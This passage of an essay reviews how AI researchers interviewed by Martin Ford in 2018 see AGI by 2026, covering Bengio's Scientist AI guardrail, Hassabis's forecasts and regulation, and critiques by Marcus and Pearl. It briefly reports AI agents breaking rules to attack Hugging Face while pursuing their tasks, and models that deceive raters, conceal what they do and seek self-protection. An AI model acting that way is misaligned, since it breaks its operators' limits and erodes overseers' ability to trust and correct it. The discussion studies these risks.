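The report also became outdated quickly. It says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by May, METR's figure was about three hours. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later.

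### LawZero and the Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organization in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* By September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany had added 300 million Canadian dollars, The Korea Times reports in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's main project is a system Bengio calls Scientist AI.

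The project depends on the idea that a system can predict what an agent will do without being an agent itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system with no goals of its own. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. People could use the system for scientific research, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help design more capable AI safely.

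*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The design starts by separating facts from claims. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "this software patch is safe" learns to write sentences like it. The Scientist AI would record only that a certain company wrote the sentence on a certain date, and would treat the patch's safety as an unknown to estimate. Direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts.

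It would estimate such unknowns with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that something is true by how much likelier the evidence is if it's true than if it's false. Suppose nine in ten patches are safe, so the odds are 9 to 1. Suppose also that companies call 95 percent of their safe patches safe, and 90 percent of their unsafe ones. The company's statement then raises the odds only to

9 × 0.95/0.90 = 9.5 to 1,

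or about 90.5 percent. Now suppose the patch passes an independent test that 95 percent of safe patches pass but only 10 percent of unsafe ones. The odds rise to 9.5 × 0.95/0.10, or about 90 to 1, which is nearly 99 percent. A system that merely imitated companies would call almost every patch safe.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for everything people have written, so a neural network would approximate it. The network could also generate intermediate statements, such as "the patch changes how passwords are stored", and estimate the probability of each, so that people could inspect the reasoning.

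Under the most important rule, developers would train the network on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. They also couldn't choose between two versions by seeing which did better in the world. If a prediction influenced events, the results could go into the data for a later system, but only as ordinary observations.

### Checking an agent's actions

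*AI Safety (2026)* gives the example of an AI agent that wants to install a software patch. Before it may do so, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms. In Bengio and colleagues' version, it compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. If those probabilities are p₁ and p₀, it blocks the action when

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is the largest increase people are willing to accept.

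Suppose the chance of a serious outage is 0.1 percent without the patch and 1 percent with it. The odds are about ten times as high with the patch, so the left side is about 2.3. A guardrail that let the odds at most double would have α = 0.69 and would block the patch.

The same guardrail would allow an action that raised the risk from 10 to 15 percent, since that doesn't quite double the odds, although it adds over five times as much risk in absolute terms. People would have to choose the threshold carefully and say which harms matter, because Bengio's design doesn't settle those questions.

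LeCun and Russell propose machines that would choose their own actions. Bengio would keep the predictor separate from any program that acts, and write that program as explicit code that people can audit.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious worry is that a very capable predictor might become an agent anyway and learn to influence the world to make its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards this. The 2025 paper also suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it couldn't, for example, sway an election by forecasting the winner.

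Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer that to cause a major disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few possible predictors do so. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But the theorem doesn't show that either number is small. The paper argues for that separately, and its arguments are plausible, but engineers would need to test them on real systems.

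A predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. Bengio and colleagues reply that its reasoning has to pass through statements in ordinary language, which people can check for consistency. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network might contain information that it can't express in words, but they argue that such a network would be dangerous only if it made coordinated errors.

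A bigger gap is that the safety argument, which covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, doesn't cover one that misses a danger because the data contain too little information about it. The argument also excludes deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the system, and agents that people build on top of the system. The method for separating facts from claims is so far a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

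Guardrails also have a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any nontrivial kind of dangerous program behavior, no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. A cautious guardrail that blocks some harmless programs could still stop all the dangerous ones, but a company in a race might be tempted to loosen it to let more harmless programs through. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent checks and other controls.

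The hardest problem may be political, because even a perfect Scientist AI wouldn't stop a company from building an ordinary agent without the guardrail. Bengio proposes making safety a legal requirement.

### His position in late 2026

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio attributed the year's incidents to how companies train their models. The models first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. Both stages can encourage a model to protect itself and seek control without anyone intending it, as in Russell's coffee example. Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses, but if they are right, the misbehavior could get more serious as the models improve.

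LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly built sandboxes and said the agents had done what they were asked. Bengio says they acted against instructions. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents broke rules while trying to do well on their assigned tasks. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, supports part of each view. The panel found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

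Bengio's own forecast that month was stronger. He said it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through people's defenses if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves the alignment problem (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)). The forecast assumes that alignment remains unsolved, so it isn't a probability of catastrophe. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had written that the likelihood of catastrophe was very hard to determine, and that this uncertainty was a reason for caution.

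On September 23, Bengio asked for licensing and compulsory liability insurance (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. He also named misuse and the concentration of power as global threats alongside loss of control, so he hasn't dropped his earlier concerns.

In the Transformer essay, published on October 8, he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He doubted that governments would regulate in time and thought safety teams weren't slowing the race enough. He acknowledged that researchers inside the companies have more information and resources. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he invites those who leave to join efforts such as LawZero. If many of them left, the companies might become less careful, and he says little about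 that risk.

He also wrote there that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". It makes more sense to read this as a demand that companies stop taking risks on everyone else's behalf, which is also Russell's complaint, than to take it literally. A literal reading would rule out his own project, because the safety theorem for Scientist AI guarantees only that the probability of danger is small. He was still alarmed by November 24, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. But he told the Security Council he was confident that people could build AI that demonstrably stays under their control, and in October he wrote that he had never been more confident of being on a path to it.

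## Demis Hassabis: the builder who was confident the risks could be managed

Demis Hassabis told Ford he was "very confident" that people would manage the risks of advanced AI. He was then running DeepMind, the largest effort aimed directly at AGI, and he expected researchers to understand AI systems much better within a decade. He is still hopeful, but in July 2026 he wrote that progress was outpacing understanding and that the world wasn't giving itself the time it needed.

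Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games and took a PhD in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and he is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change followed model delays and a string of high-profile exits. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (ANI, 2026) reports his explanation that leaving daily operations would let him focus on the broader development of AGI.

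### Learning by trial and error

Hassabis expected to reach AGI by combining reinforcement learning with deep learning. DeepMind's first big success with this combination was a program that learned to play Atari games from the 1970s. It began with Pong, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. The program received only the score and the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. In a talk at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the program kept losing 21–0 for months, then won a point, and before long was winning whole games.

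Pong is hard to learn this way because a point comes long after the moves that earned it. One solution is temporal difference learning, which Hassabis told Ford the brain also uses. The program estimates the value V of each situation s, then corrects the estimate when it sees what happens next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is any reward received on the way to the next situation s′, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α is the size of the correction. Suppose the program values its position at 0.5, then reaches one it values at 0.8 without scoring. Its first estimate now looks too low, so if γ is 1 and α is 0.1, it raises that estimate to 0.53. The Atari program used a version of this method that values each possible move.

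Hassabis took the brain as proof that reinforcement learning could work on a much larger scale, because dopamine neurons track the same kind of prediction error that reinforcement learning uses. He used such evidence to decide which ideas deserved another two years when they weren't working. This is a good reason to persist, but evolution also gave the brain a lot of structure, and engineers might not find an equivalent.

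Ford objected that children seem to learn mostly by watching and exploring, without a specific goal. Hassabis agreed that AGI would need unsupervised learning too, but suggested that rewards might guide even that, because the brain seems to find new information rewarding in itself.

He named several milestones that AI had yet to reach: learning abstract concepts and transferring knowledge to unfamiliar tasks, understanding language better, and manipulating symbols as older AI programs did. "We're a long way from all of those," he said. Language turned out to be much closer. At Stanford he called the success of transformers with language "probably the only surprise" in the science over 15 years. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in a real or simulated world. He suspects that reinforcement learning helped, because human testers who rate a model's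 answers pass on some of their own experience of the world. If so, its role in language models was still smaller than the leading one he gave it in 2018.

### The black-box forecast

Hassabis placed himself "in the middle" on the dangers of AI. He thought AI would be the most beneficial thing ever to happen to humanity and considered the technology itself neutral, but he accepted that the alignment problem needed far more research. He told Ford that five years earlier people "might as well have been talking about philosophy", because no system did anything interesting enough to study, but that by then researchers could take AlphaGo apart and experiment on it.

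He therefore predicted that over the next decade most AI systems would stop being black boxes "in the sense that we mean now". He expected researchers to learn how the systems worked and what their mathematical limits were, and to use that knowledge to work out how to control them. He thought this better understanding would dispel many outsiders' fears.

A neural network is a black box even to its developers. They can read every weight, but a trillion numbers don't explain why a model gave a particular answer. One common way to look inside starts with h, the list of numbers that a layer produces while the model is working. Researchers train a second network to rewrite h as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection:

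h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in one of their models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its strength, the model answered that it was the bridge. So researchers can find some of the concepts a leading model uses and show that they affect its behavior.

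They can't do this for everything in a model. The sum is only approximate, people have to guess what each pattern means, and failing to find a pattern for deception doesn't prove there isn't one. In 2025 DeepMind's own interpretability team cut back its work on the method after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests. Nobody can yet inspect a leading model and certify that it has no hidden aims, and Hassabis's argument for confidence depends on being able to do so.

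His forecast runs until 2028, but he no longer talks as if it were on track. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that interpreting and controlling increasingly autonomous systems was an "extremely difficult challenge". In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that advances "are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He also recommended that models write out their reasoning in words people can read. Written reasoning is useful, but it may not match what produced the model's answer, and it would matter much less if people could read a model's internal workings directly.

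In fairness, Hassabis could not have known how much the systems would change. Researchers have better tools than they had in 2018, but they are using them on models vastly larger than AlphaGo.

He still takes a middle position. He told Perrigo that the risk of AI seeking power was unknown, because very smart people disagreed about it, and that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". Disagreement is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't make the middle more likely to be right. In the 2026 essay, he is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he says they aren't currently doing.

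### Two to three years

Hassabis gives no date for AGI in the published interview with Ford. For a long time afterwards he said it was at least five to ten years away, according to the Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). He then shortened his estimate several times in 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) gives his April forecast and the one he made to the Wall Street Journal in October.

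| Date | Forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Maybe five to ten years, though sooner wouldn't surprise him | 2030–2035 | Perrigo |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | "Only a few short years away" | None given | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

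The automated transcript behind the May entry prints "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which probably means 2030. That fits what he said the same month in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. He was also increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical approach.

The middle of his range moved from about 2032 to about 2029 in roughly a year and a half. He hasn't said that he sees a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by these dates, so they aren't strictly comparable with the guesses in Ford's poll. But his range now leaves little time to gain the understanding he was counting on.

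Hassabis still defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, a stricter definition than most. He told Perrigo that other people had watered the term down, perhaps to raise money. He expected AI to soon solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, but he didn't think that would be enough to qualify as AGI. AGI would also have to come up with questions as interesting as those.

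He has proposed a test for this, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 程 describes a harder version, in which the system knows only the science of 1901 and must produce Einstein's papers of 1905. The year matters a lot because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the system would start with some of his best clues.

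The test is a good way to tell discovery from recall, because the answer wouldn't be in the training data. But it would be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and a system might fail because it had too little training data. The people running the test would also have to avoid hinting at the answer. And a system could be dangerous without passing, for example if it could break into computers.

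### A race after all

When Ford asked about competition with China, Hassabis answered, "I don't think it's a race in that sense". He knew the Chinese researchers, everyone published openly, and the Chinese company Tencent had built a copy of AlphaGo. By 2026 he was describing a "double race", between companies and between countries. He called the race between companies "pretty life or death" for them, and said there might never have been fiercer competition in any industry.

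At Stanford he also said that he had been very worried about a race 10 and 15 years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with his calm answer in 2018, although Ford had asked only about China. He may have thought then that friendly relations between researchers would restrain the competition.

He calls the present situation a prisoners' dilemma. In this illustration, the numbers show how well things turn out for one laboratory, depending on what it and its rival do:

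| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Laboratory rushes | 4 | 2 |

Each laboratory does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful. If a regulator imposed a penalty of 2 on rushing, the bottom row would become 2 and 0, and being careful would be the better choice in both cases. The dilemma also disappears if a laboratory believes that rushing is likely to kill everyone, including its own staff. The companies' behavior suggests that they consider the extra danger small, or expect a rival to create it anyway.

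Hassabis says he would have preferred to build AGI in an international research center like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, with the best scientists checking each step. This might have delayed AGI by ten years, but specialized systems such as AlphaFold would have brought many of the benefits in the meantime. He says chatbots ended that hope because they made general AI a commercial product that companies could improve with money and engineering.

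Critics of the AI companies argue that a developer who warns of danger while building the technology adds to the race. Bengio's call for safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies rests on similar reasoning. The critics can point to Hassabis's own statements. He told Ford that he sold DeepMind to Google because its resources would let him pursue AGI "much more quickly". In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said Google had published nearly all its innovations, including AlphaGo and transformers, and that this "makes progress go faster".

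Hassabis came closest to replying at Stanford, where he said that DeepMind is "only one actor" and that any company that takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to those that don't. He also said he would be much more worried about disease and climate change if AI weren't coming. This prisoners' dilemma explains why DeepMind wouldn't slow down alone in 2026, but not why he sped up in 2014, when by his own account he already feared a race. His better defense is that he has been "building influence" to change the rules, and he has now said what he wants them to be.

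### The rules he wants

Hassabis told Ford that any regulation would have to be international, because it "doesn't work if some countries don't adopt those principles". He repeated this in February 2025 at a summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety. But he had no specific plan for getting countries to agree.

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposes starting with the United States, which would set up a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being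 deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to see a U.S.-led global AI watchdog working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He called recent AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea.

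Compulsory tests would work like the penalty in the table above, but a voluntary stage doesn't remove the dilemma, because a company that skipped the review could release its model sooner. The plan also focuses on models about to go on sale, so it might miss dangers from models a company uses only internally. And America could keep an untested Chinese model out of its own market, but it couldn't prevent the model from being sold in China.

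In October, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that hurried laws about a technology nobody fully understands would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none, according to 澎湃新闻. This fits his plan for a standards body, which could revise its tests every few months, as legislators can't do with a law. But if AGI is two or three years away and understanding is falling behind, waiting to understand the technology well could leave no rules in place when they matter most.

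### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Hassabis wanted to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, and he had signed the pledge against them. DeepMind had gone further when it joined Google, by obtaining a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Google's AI principles, published in 2018, ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

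Google dropped those commitments in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another of Ford's interviewees, announced the new principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would consider whether the work needed custom technology or could use what was widely available.

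"Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that circumstances had changed, because democratic values were under threat and anyone could now obtain a capable language model. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but added that some countries were building them and "that's just a reality". When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised to pursue AGI, he answered, "No, I don't think so." He said Google planned to focus on work such as defending against cyberattacks and biological threats.

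His stated view of autonomous weapons has therefore not changed, though he sounded more resigned than in 2018. Google's policy changed more than he suggested. A company can't easily explain away breaking a flat ban on weapons work, but if its managers can instead weigh benefits against risks in private, they can reach almost any answer. The wide availability of good models is also a weak reason for Google to take part, because armed forces that can get one elsewhere have less need of Google's.

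On May 1, 2026, the US Department of War listed Google among eight companies with agreements to use AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, the safety researcher who criticized the 2019 coffee-robot debate, opposed the deal while working at DeepMind. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Hassabis kept insisting that the principles "haven't changed". In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned. She left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

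### Sharing the gains

Hassabis told Ford that if AI produced great wealth, the key thing was to share it with everyone, perhaps through a basic income. He didn't say who would arrange this. His father had told him that people in the late 1960s seriously wondered what everyone would do in the 1980s, when they expected nobody would have to work.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that he meant it. In 2018 he mentioned protein folding as a problem AI might soon help with. By then, biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in some 50 years of experiments. DeepMind later used AlphaFold to predict about 200 million and released them for free. He told the Stanford audience that three million researchers in 190 countries use them. He hopes that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded on this work, will make enough money from treating diseases of rich countries to develop cures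 for diseases of poorer countries without needing to profit from them.

Redistributing the income of a whole economy is much harder than giving away a database, and Hassabis's ideas about how to do it are still vague. In 2025 he told Perrigo that he hadn't spent much time on how it would happen, though he probably should. He expected cheap energy and mining in space to end most scarcity. Perrigo replied that somebody would still own the asteroids, and that workers whose labor nobody needed could no longer pressure a government by striking. "Maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better," Hassabis said of democracy, and admitted that he didn't know what.

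## The other fifteen interviewees, and who signed later warnings

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Judea Pearl told Ford that deep learning and reinforcement learning, which Hassabis was combining, wouldn't produce AGI alone. But they disagreed about the danger. Marcus thought AI was unlikely to escape control any time soon, whereas Pearl said people were "breeding a new species of intelligent animals". Doubts about deep learning therefore don't reliably show how worried someone was. Signatures on open letters also need careful interpretation, since Marcus signed a call to pause AI, and Hassabis kept building AI after signing a warning that it could cause extinction.

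### Marcus and the rules that networks miss

Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn language. In Packt Publishing's transcript, he describes analyzing 11,000 past-tense utterances by children, who sometimes say "goed" or "breaked". He and the psychologist Steven Pinker concluded that children use both memory and a rule. Memory works by similarity, so "sing" and "sang" help a child with "ring" and "rang". The rule, "add -ed", works even for a verb like "rouge" that sounds like nothing the child has heard. Marcus thought neural networks were good at the memory part but weak at the rule.

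In 1999 he found that seven-month-old babies already pick up abstract rules. The babies listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na", which follow the pattern A-B-B. They then looked longer when they heard "wo fe wo", which breaks the pattern, than when they heard "wo fe fe", even though the syllables in both were new to them.

An example from Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* shows why a simple network struggles with this. Suppose it learns to copy four-digit binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which end in 0. A person who had seen 0010 copied as 0010 and 0110 as 0110 would copy 1111 as 1111. The network tends to answer 1110. Gradient descent changes the weight on a connection from an input x by

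Δw = −η·δ·x,

where δ measures the error at the other end of the connection and η is the small number that limits each change. The last digit is always 0 in training, so x is 0, the weight never changes, and the network never learns what to do with a 1 in that position.

Marcus wanted developers to build in some abilities and knowledge from the start, such as the ability to handle symbols and the knowledge that objects move along connected paths. He also wanted them to combine deep learning with older, rule-based AI. To show what went wrong without this, he cited a Google program that captioned photographs. It recognized children playing frisbee, because it had seen many such pictures, but described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. He also thought machines lacked common sense. Nobody has to explain to a person that a cycling route from New York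 to Boston won't go underwater or through California.

A good model in 2026 could handle both examples, partly because it trains on more data, but also because the transformer learns some of the rules Marcus had in mind. It uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it can apply what it learns about copying in one place everywhere else. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, even in random sequences. That is close to a rule with variables: if A came before B last time, expect B after A now. Marcus was right about the simple network, but developers didn't have to write the rule in by hand.

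Marcus has a better claim to have been right about combining methods. Current models often write and run a program when they need an exact answer, and in 2025 he argued that such tools had vindicated him. They do supply the symbol handling he asked for, but the network's output determines which program runs. The network also learned from text that toasters are smaller than cars, which he had expected would take special effort to encode.

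Marcus told Ford that AGI might arrive in 2030 "if we're phenomenally lucky", more likely in 2050, and at worst in 2130. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that it wouldn't exist by the end of 2029. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed five tests:

- follow a film;
- understand a novel;
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
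- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk didn't take the bet. To win, he would have needed AI to do three of the five tasks. AI can now do the last one, and the kitchen task is probably the furthest off. In September 2025 Marcus was still arguing in the New York Times that making language models bigger wouldn't produce AGI.

He was also too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He told Ford that a taxi able to drive itself anywhere was at least a decade away, because a busy city produces endless situations that aren't in the data. He said 99.99 percent accuracy would be far too low. If that means one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, he was right, since American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. But Waymo was carrying passengers around San Francisco well before 2028, although with remote human help.

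Marcus thought the probability of disaster from the alignment problem was clearly above zero, but he was more worried about bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. He also pointed out that machines had gone from losing at checkers to winning at Go in 60 years while "machine malevolence" had stayed at zero. That is weak reassurance, because the paperclip machine in Bostrom's thought experiment causes disaster without being malevolent.

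### Pearl and the rooster

Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, largely for showing how machines could reason efficiently about probabilities, but he came to think that probabilities weren't enough. He told Ford that deep learning amounted to "curve fitting", meaning fitting a very complicated function to a cloud of data points. He said that no fit, however good, could tell a machine what would happen if someone acted, or what would have happened if they had acted differently.

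One of his examples was that science had no mathematical way to write that the rooster doesn't cause the sun to rise. Suppose someone checks a farm at random times and finds the rooster crowing half the time. It is light 90 percent of the time when the rooster crows and 10 percent of the time when it is silent, so it is light half the time overall. These figures fit two opposite theories equally well:

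| Chance that it is light | If crowing caused daylight | If daylight causes crowing |
|---|---|---|
| When the rooster happens to crow | 90% | 90% |
| When the rooster happens to be silent | 10% | 10% |
| After someone silences the rooster | 10% | 50% |

The theories disagree only in the last row. Pearl writes an action as "do", so his point is that

P(light | silent) and P(light | do(silent))

can be different, and that the first doesn't determine the second. More data from the same farm wouldn't help. Someone has to intervene or bring in an assumption about causes. The right assumption also matters in practice. People who believed that bad air caused malaria would take a breathing mask to a swamp, he said, but people who blame mosquitoes take a net.

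Pearl ranks imagining how things might have gone as the highest level of reasoning. Suppose a pupil's exam score is Y = 2X + U, where X is hours of tutoring and U is everything else. For a pupil who had three hours and scored 70, U is 64. Without tutoring, X would be 0 and U would still be 64, so the pupil would have scored 64. The calculation needs the equation as well as the scores, because it depends on what causes what. Pearl thought machines couldn't invent theories, feel regret or take responsibility without this ability.

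He thought reinforcement learning had a similar limit, since it teaches a machine only about actions it has already seen. People can work out the likely effects of banning cigarettes even though nobody has done it.

Language models can now answer questions like these. Asked what would happen if someone silenced the rooster, a current model will reply that the sun would rise anyway. In a 2023 study, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two related things caused the other in 97 percent of cases. This doesn't refute Pearl's mathematics, because a model's training text contains people's explanations and the results of their experiments, unlike the record of one farm. Pearl made the same point in 2023, telling *Amstat News*, a magazine for statisticians, that the text came from people who already had causal models of the world.

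AI agents can also intervene themselves. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program is doing a small experiment, and the three-hour software tasks that METR reported in May 2026 would be hard to complete without many such experiments. So Pearl's limit is real, but it constrained language models much less than his 2018 remarks implied. It would matter more if someone gave a model records about a new drug that nobody had written about. The model, like a human statistician, would then need to make causal assumptions or request a trial.

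Pearl saw no theoretical obstacle to AGI. He expected this new species to be tame at first, like chickens and dogs, but later to "assume their own agency". He didn't know how to be careful about this without suppressing science, and he declined to discuss regulation. In 2018 he was therefore closer to Bostrom and Russell than to most critics of deep learning.

### Ng, Etzioni and Li

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and later led AI research at Baidu, told Ford that the path to AGI was "very unclear". He was already known for saying that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that humanity was in effect already moving to Mars without asking what it would breathe there. Ng's comparison works only if the danger is far off and will give plenty of warning. An unclear path doesn't show either, since nobody can measure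 how much of it is left.

Ng has remained one of the most prominent opponents of slowing AI down. In April 2023 he and LeCun held a public discussion on why a six-month pause was a bad idea. That October he said large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. This may well describe some companies' motives, but it can't explain the warnings from Bengio, who worked for none of them. In January 2026 Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI test" in his newsletter, *The Batch*. A judge would give a machine several days of work on a computer with internet access, and the machine would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled professional. The test is a clearer target than anything in Ford's poll, and Ng proposed it partly to discourage inflated claims that AGI had arrived.

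Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which was building a collection of common-sense knowledge called Project Mosaic. Marcus told Ford that this project excited him most, because it was a second attempt at something the researcher Doug Lenat had begun in 1984 without much success. In 2019 the institute's program Aristo answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam, largely thanks to language models.

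In 2016, two years before Ford's book, Etzioni did his own poll, asking fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 thought it would take more than 25 years, and 20 said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. But 25 years isn't much time for governments to prepare.

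In 2020 Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was getting close. They included self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that could formulate their own learning problems. Self-driving cars now operate in several cities, and Hinton has described a model that designed and ran an experiment for him, which suggests progress toward programs that formulate their own learning problems. In June 2023 Etzioni wasn't persuaded by talk of existential risk, and told the New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for it. In 2024 he founded TrueMedia, a nonprofit that helped people detect faked political images and recordings.

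Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, the enormous set of labeled photographs used in the 2012 contest that revived interest in neural networks. In 2018 she called for "human-centered" AI, which meant drawing more on the study of people, helping workers instead of replacing them, and paying attention to the effects on society. In 2024 she said she didn't know what AGI meant. That year she co-founded World Labs to build models that understand three-dimensional space. LeCun also worries that current models lack this understanding.

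Li opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes, and before a summit in Paris in February 2025 she asked for policy based on science and "not science fiction". But she then helped lead an expert report on advanced AI for California's governor. She and her co-authors recommended more openness from companies, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, and wrote that if the people who predict the most extreme risks are right, doing nothing would be extremely harmful. So she takes the possibility of such risks seriously enough to want evidence about them.

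### Ten shorter answers

None of the other ten let Ford print their name beside a date by which they gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving. A dash in this table means that no view is given here, though the person may have had one.

| Person | AGI timing in 2018 | Takeover risk in 2018 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | No date | Not as worried about it as about other risks | Became Google's chief scientist in 2023 |
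| Daphne Koller | Next month or 150 years for the key idea, then decades of work | Premature to plan for | Has worked on drug discovery at Insitro |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | — | — | Co-wrote a 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI with Bengio and Russell |
| David Ferrucci | No enormous breakthrough needed | — | His company joined language models to a separate reasoning engine |
| Barbara Grosz | The wrong goal to pursue | Very distant and a distraction | Has promoted ethics teaching within computer science courses |
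| Daniela Rus | — | — | Co-founded Liquid AI, which builds compact models |
| Cynthia Breazeal | — | — | Has led an MIT program on AI education |
| Rana el Kaliouby | — | — | Sold Affectiva in 2021 and became an investor |
| James Manyika | — | — | Joined Google and signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| Bryan Johnson | — | Praised Bostrom, accused Musk of fearmongering | Turned to extending his own life |

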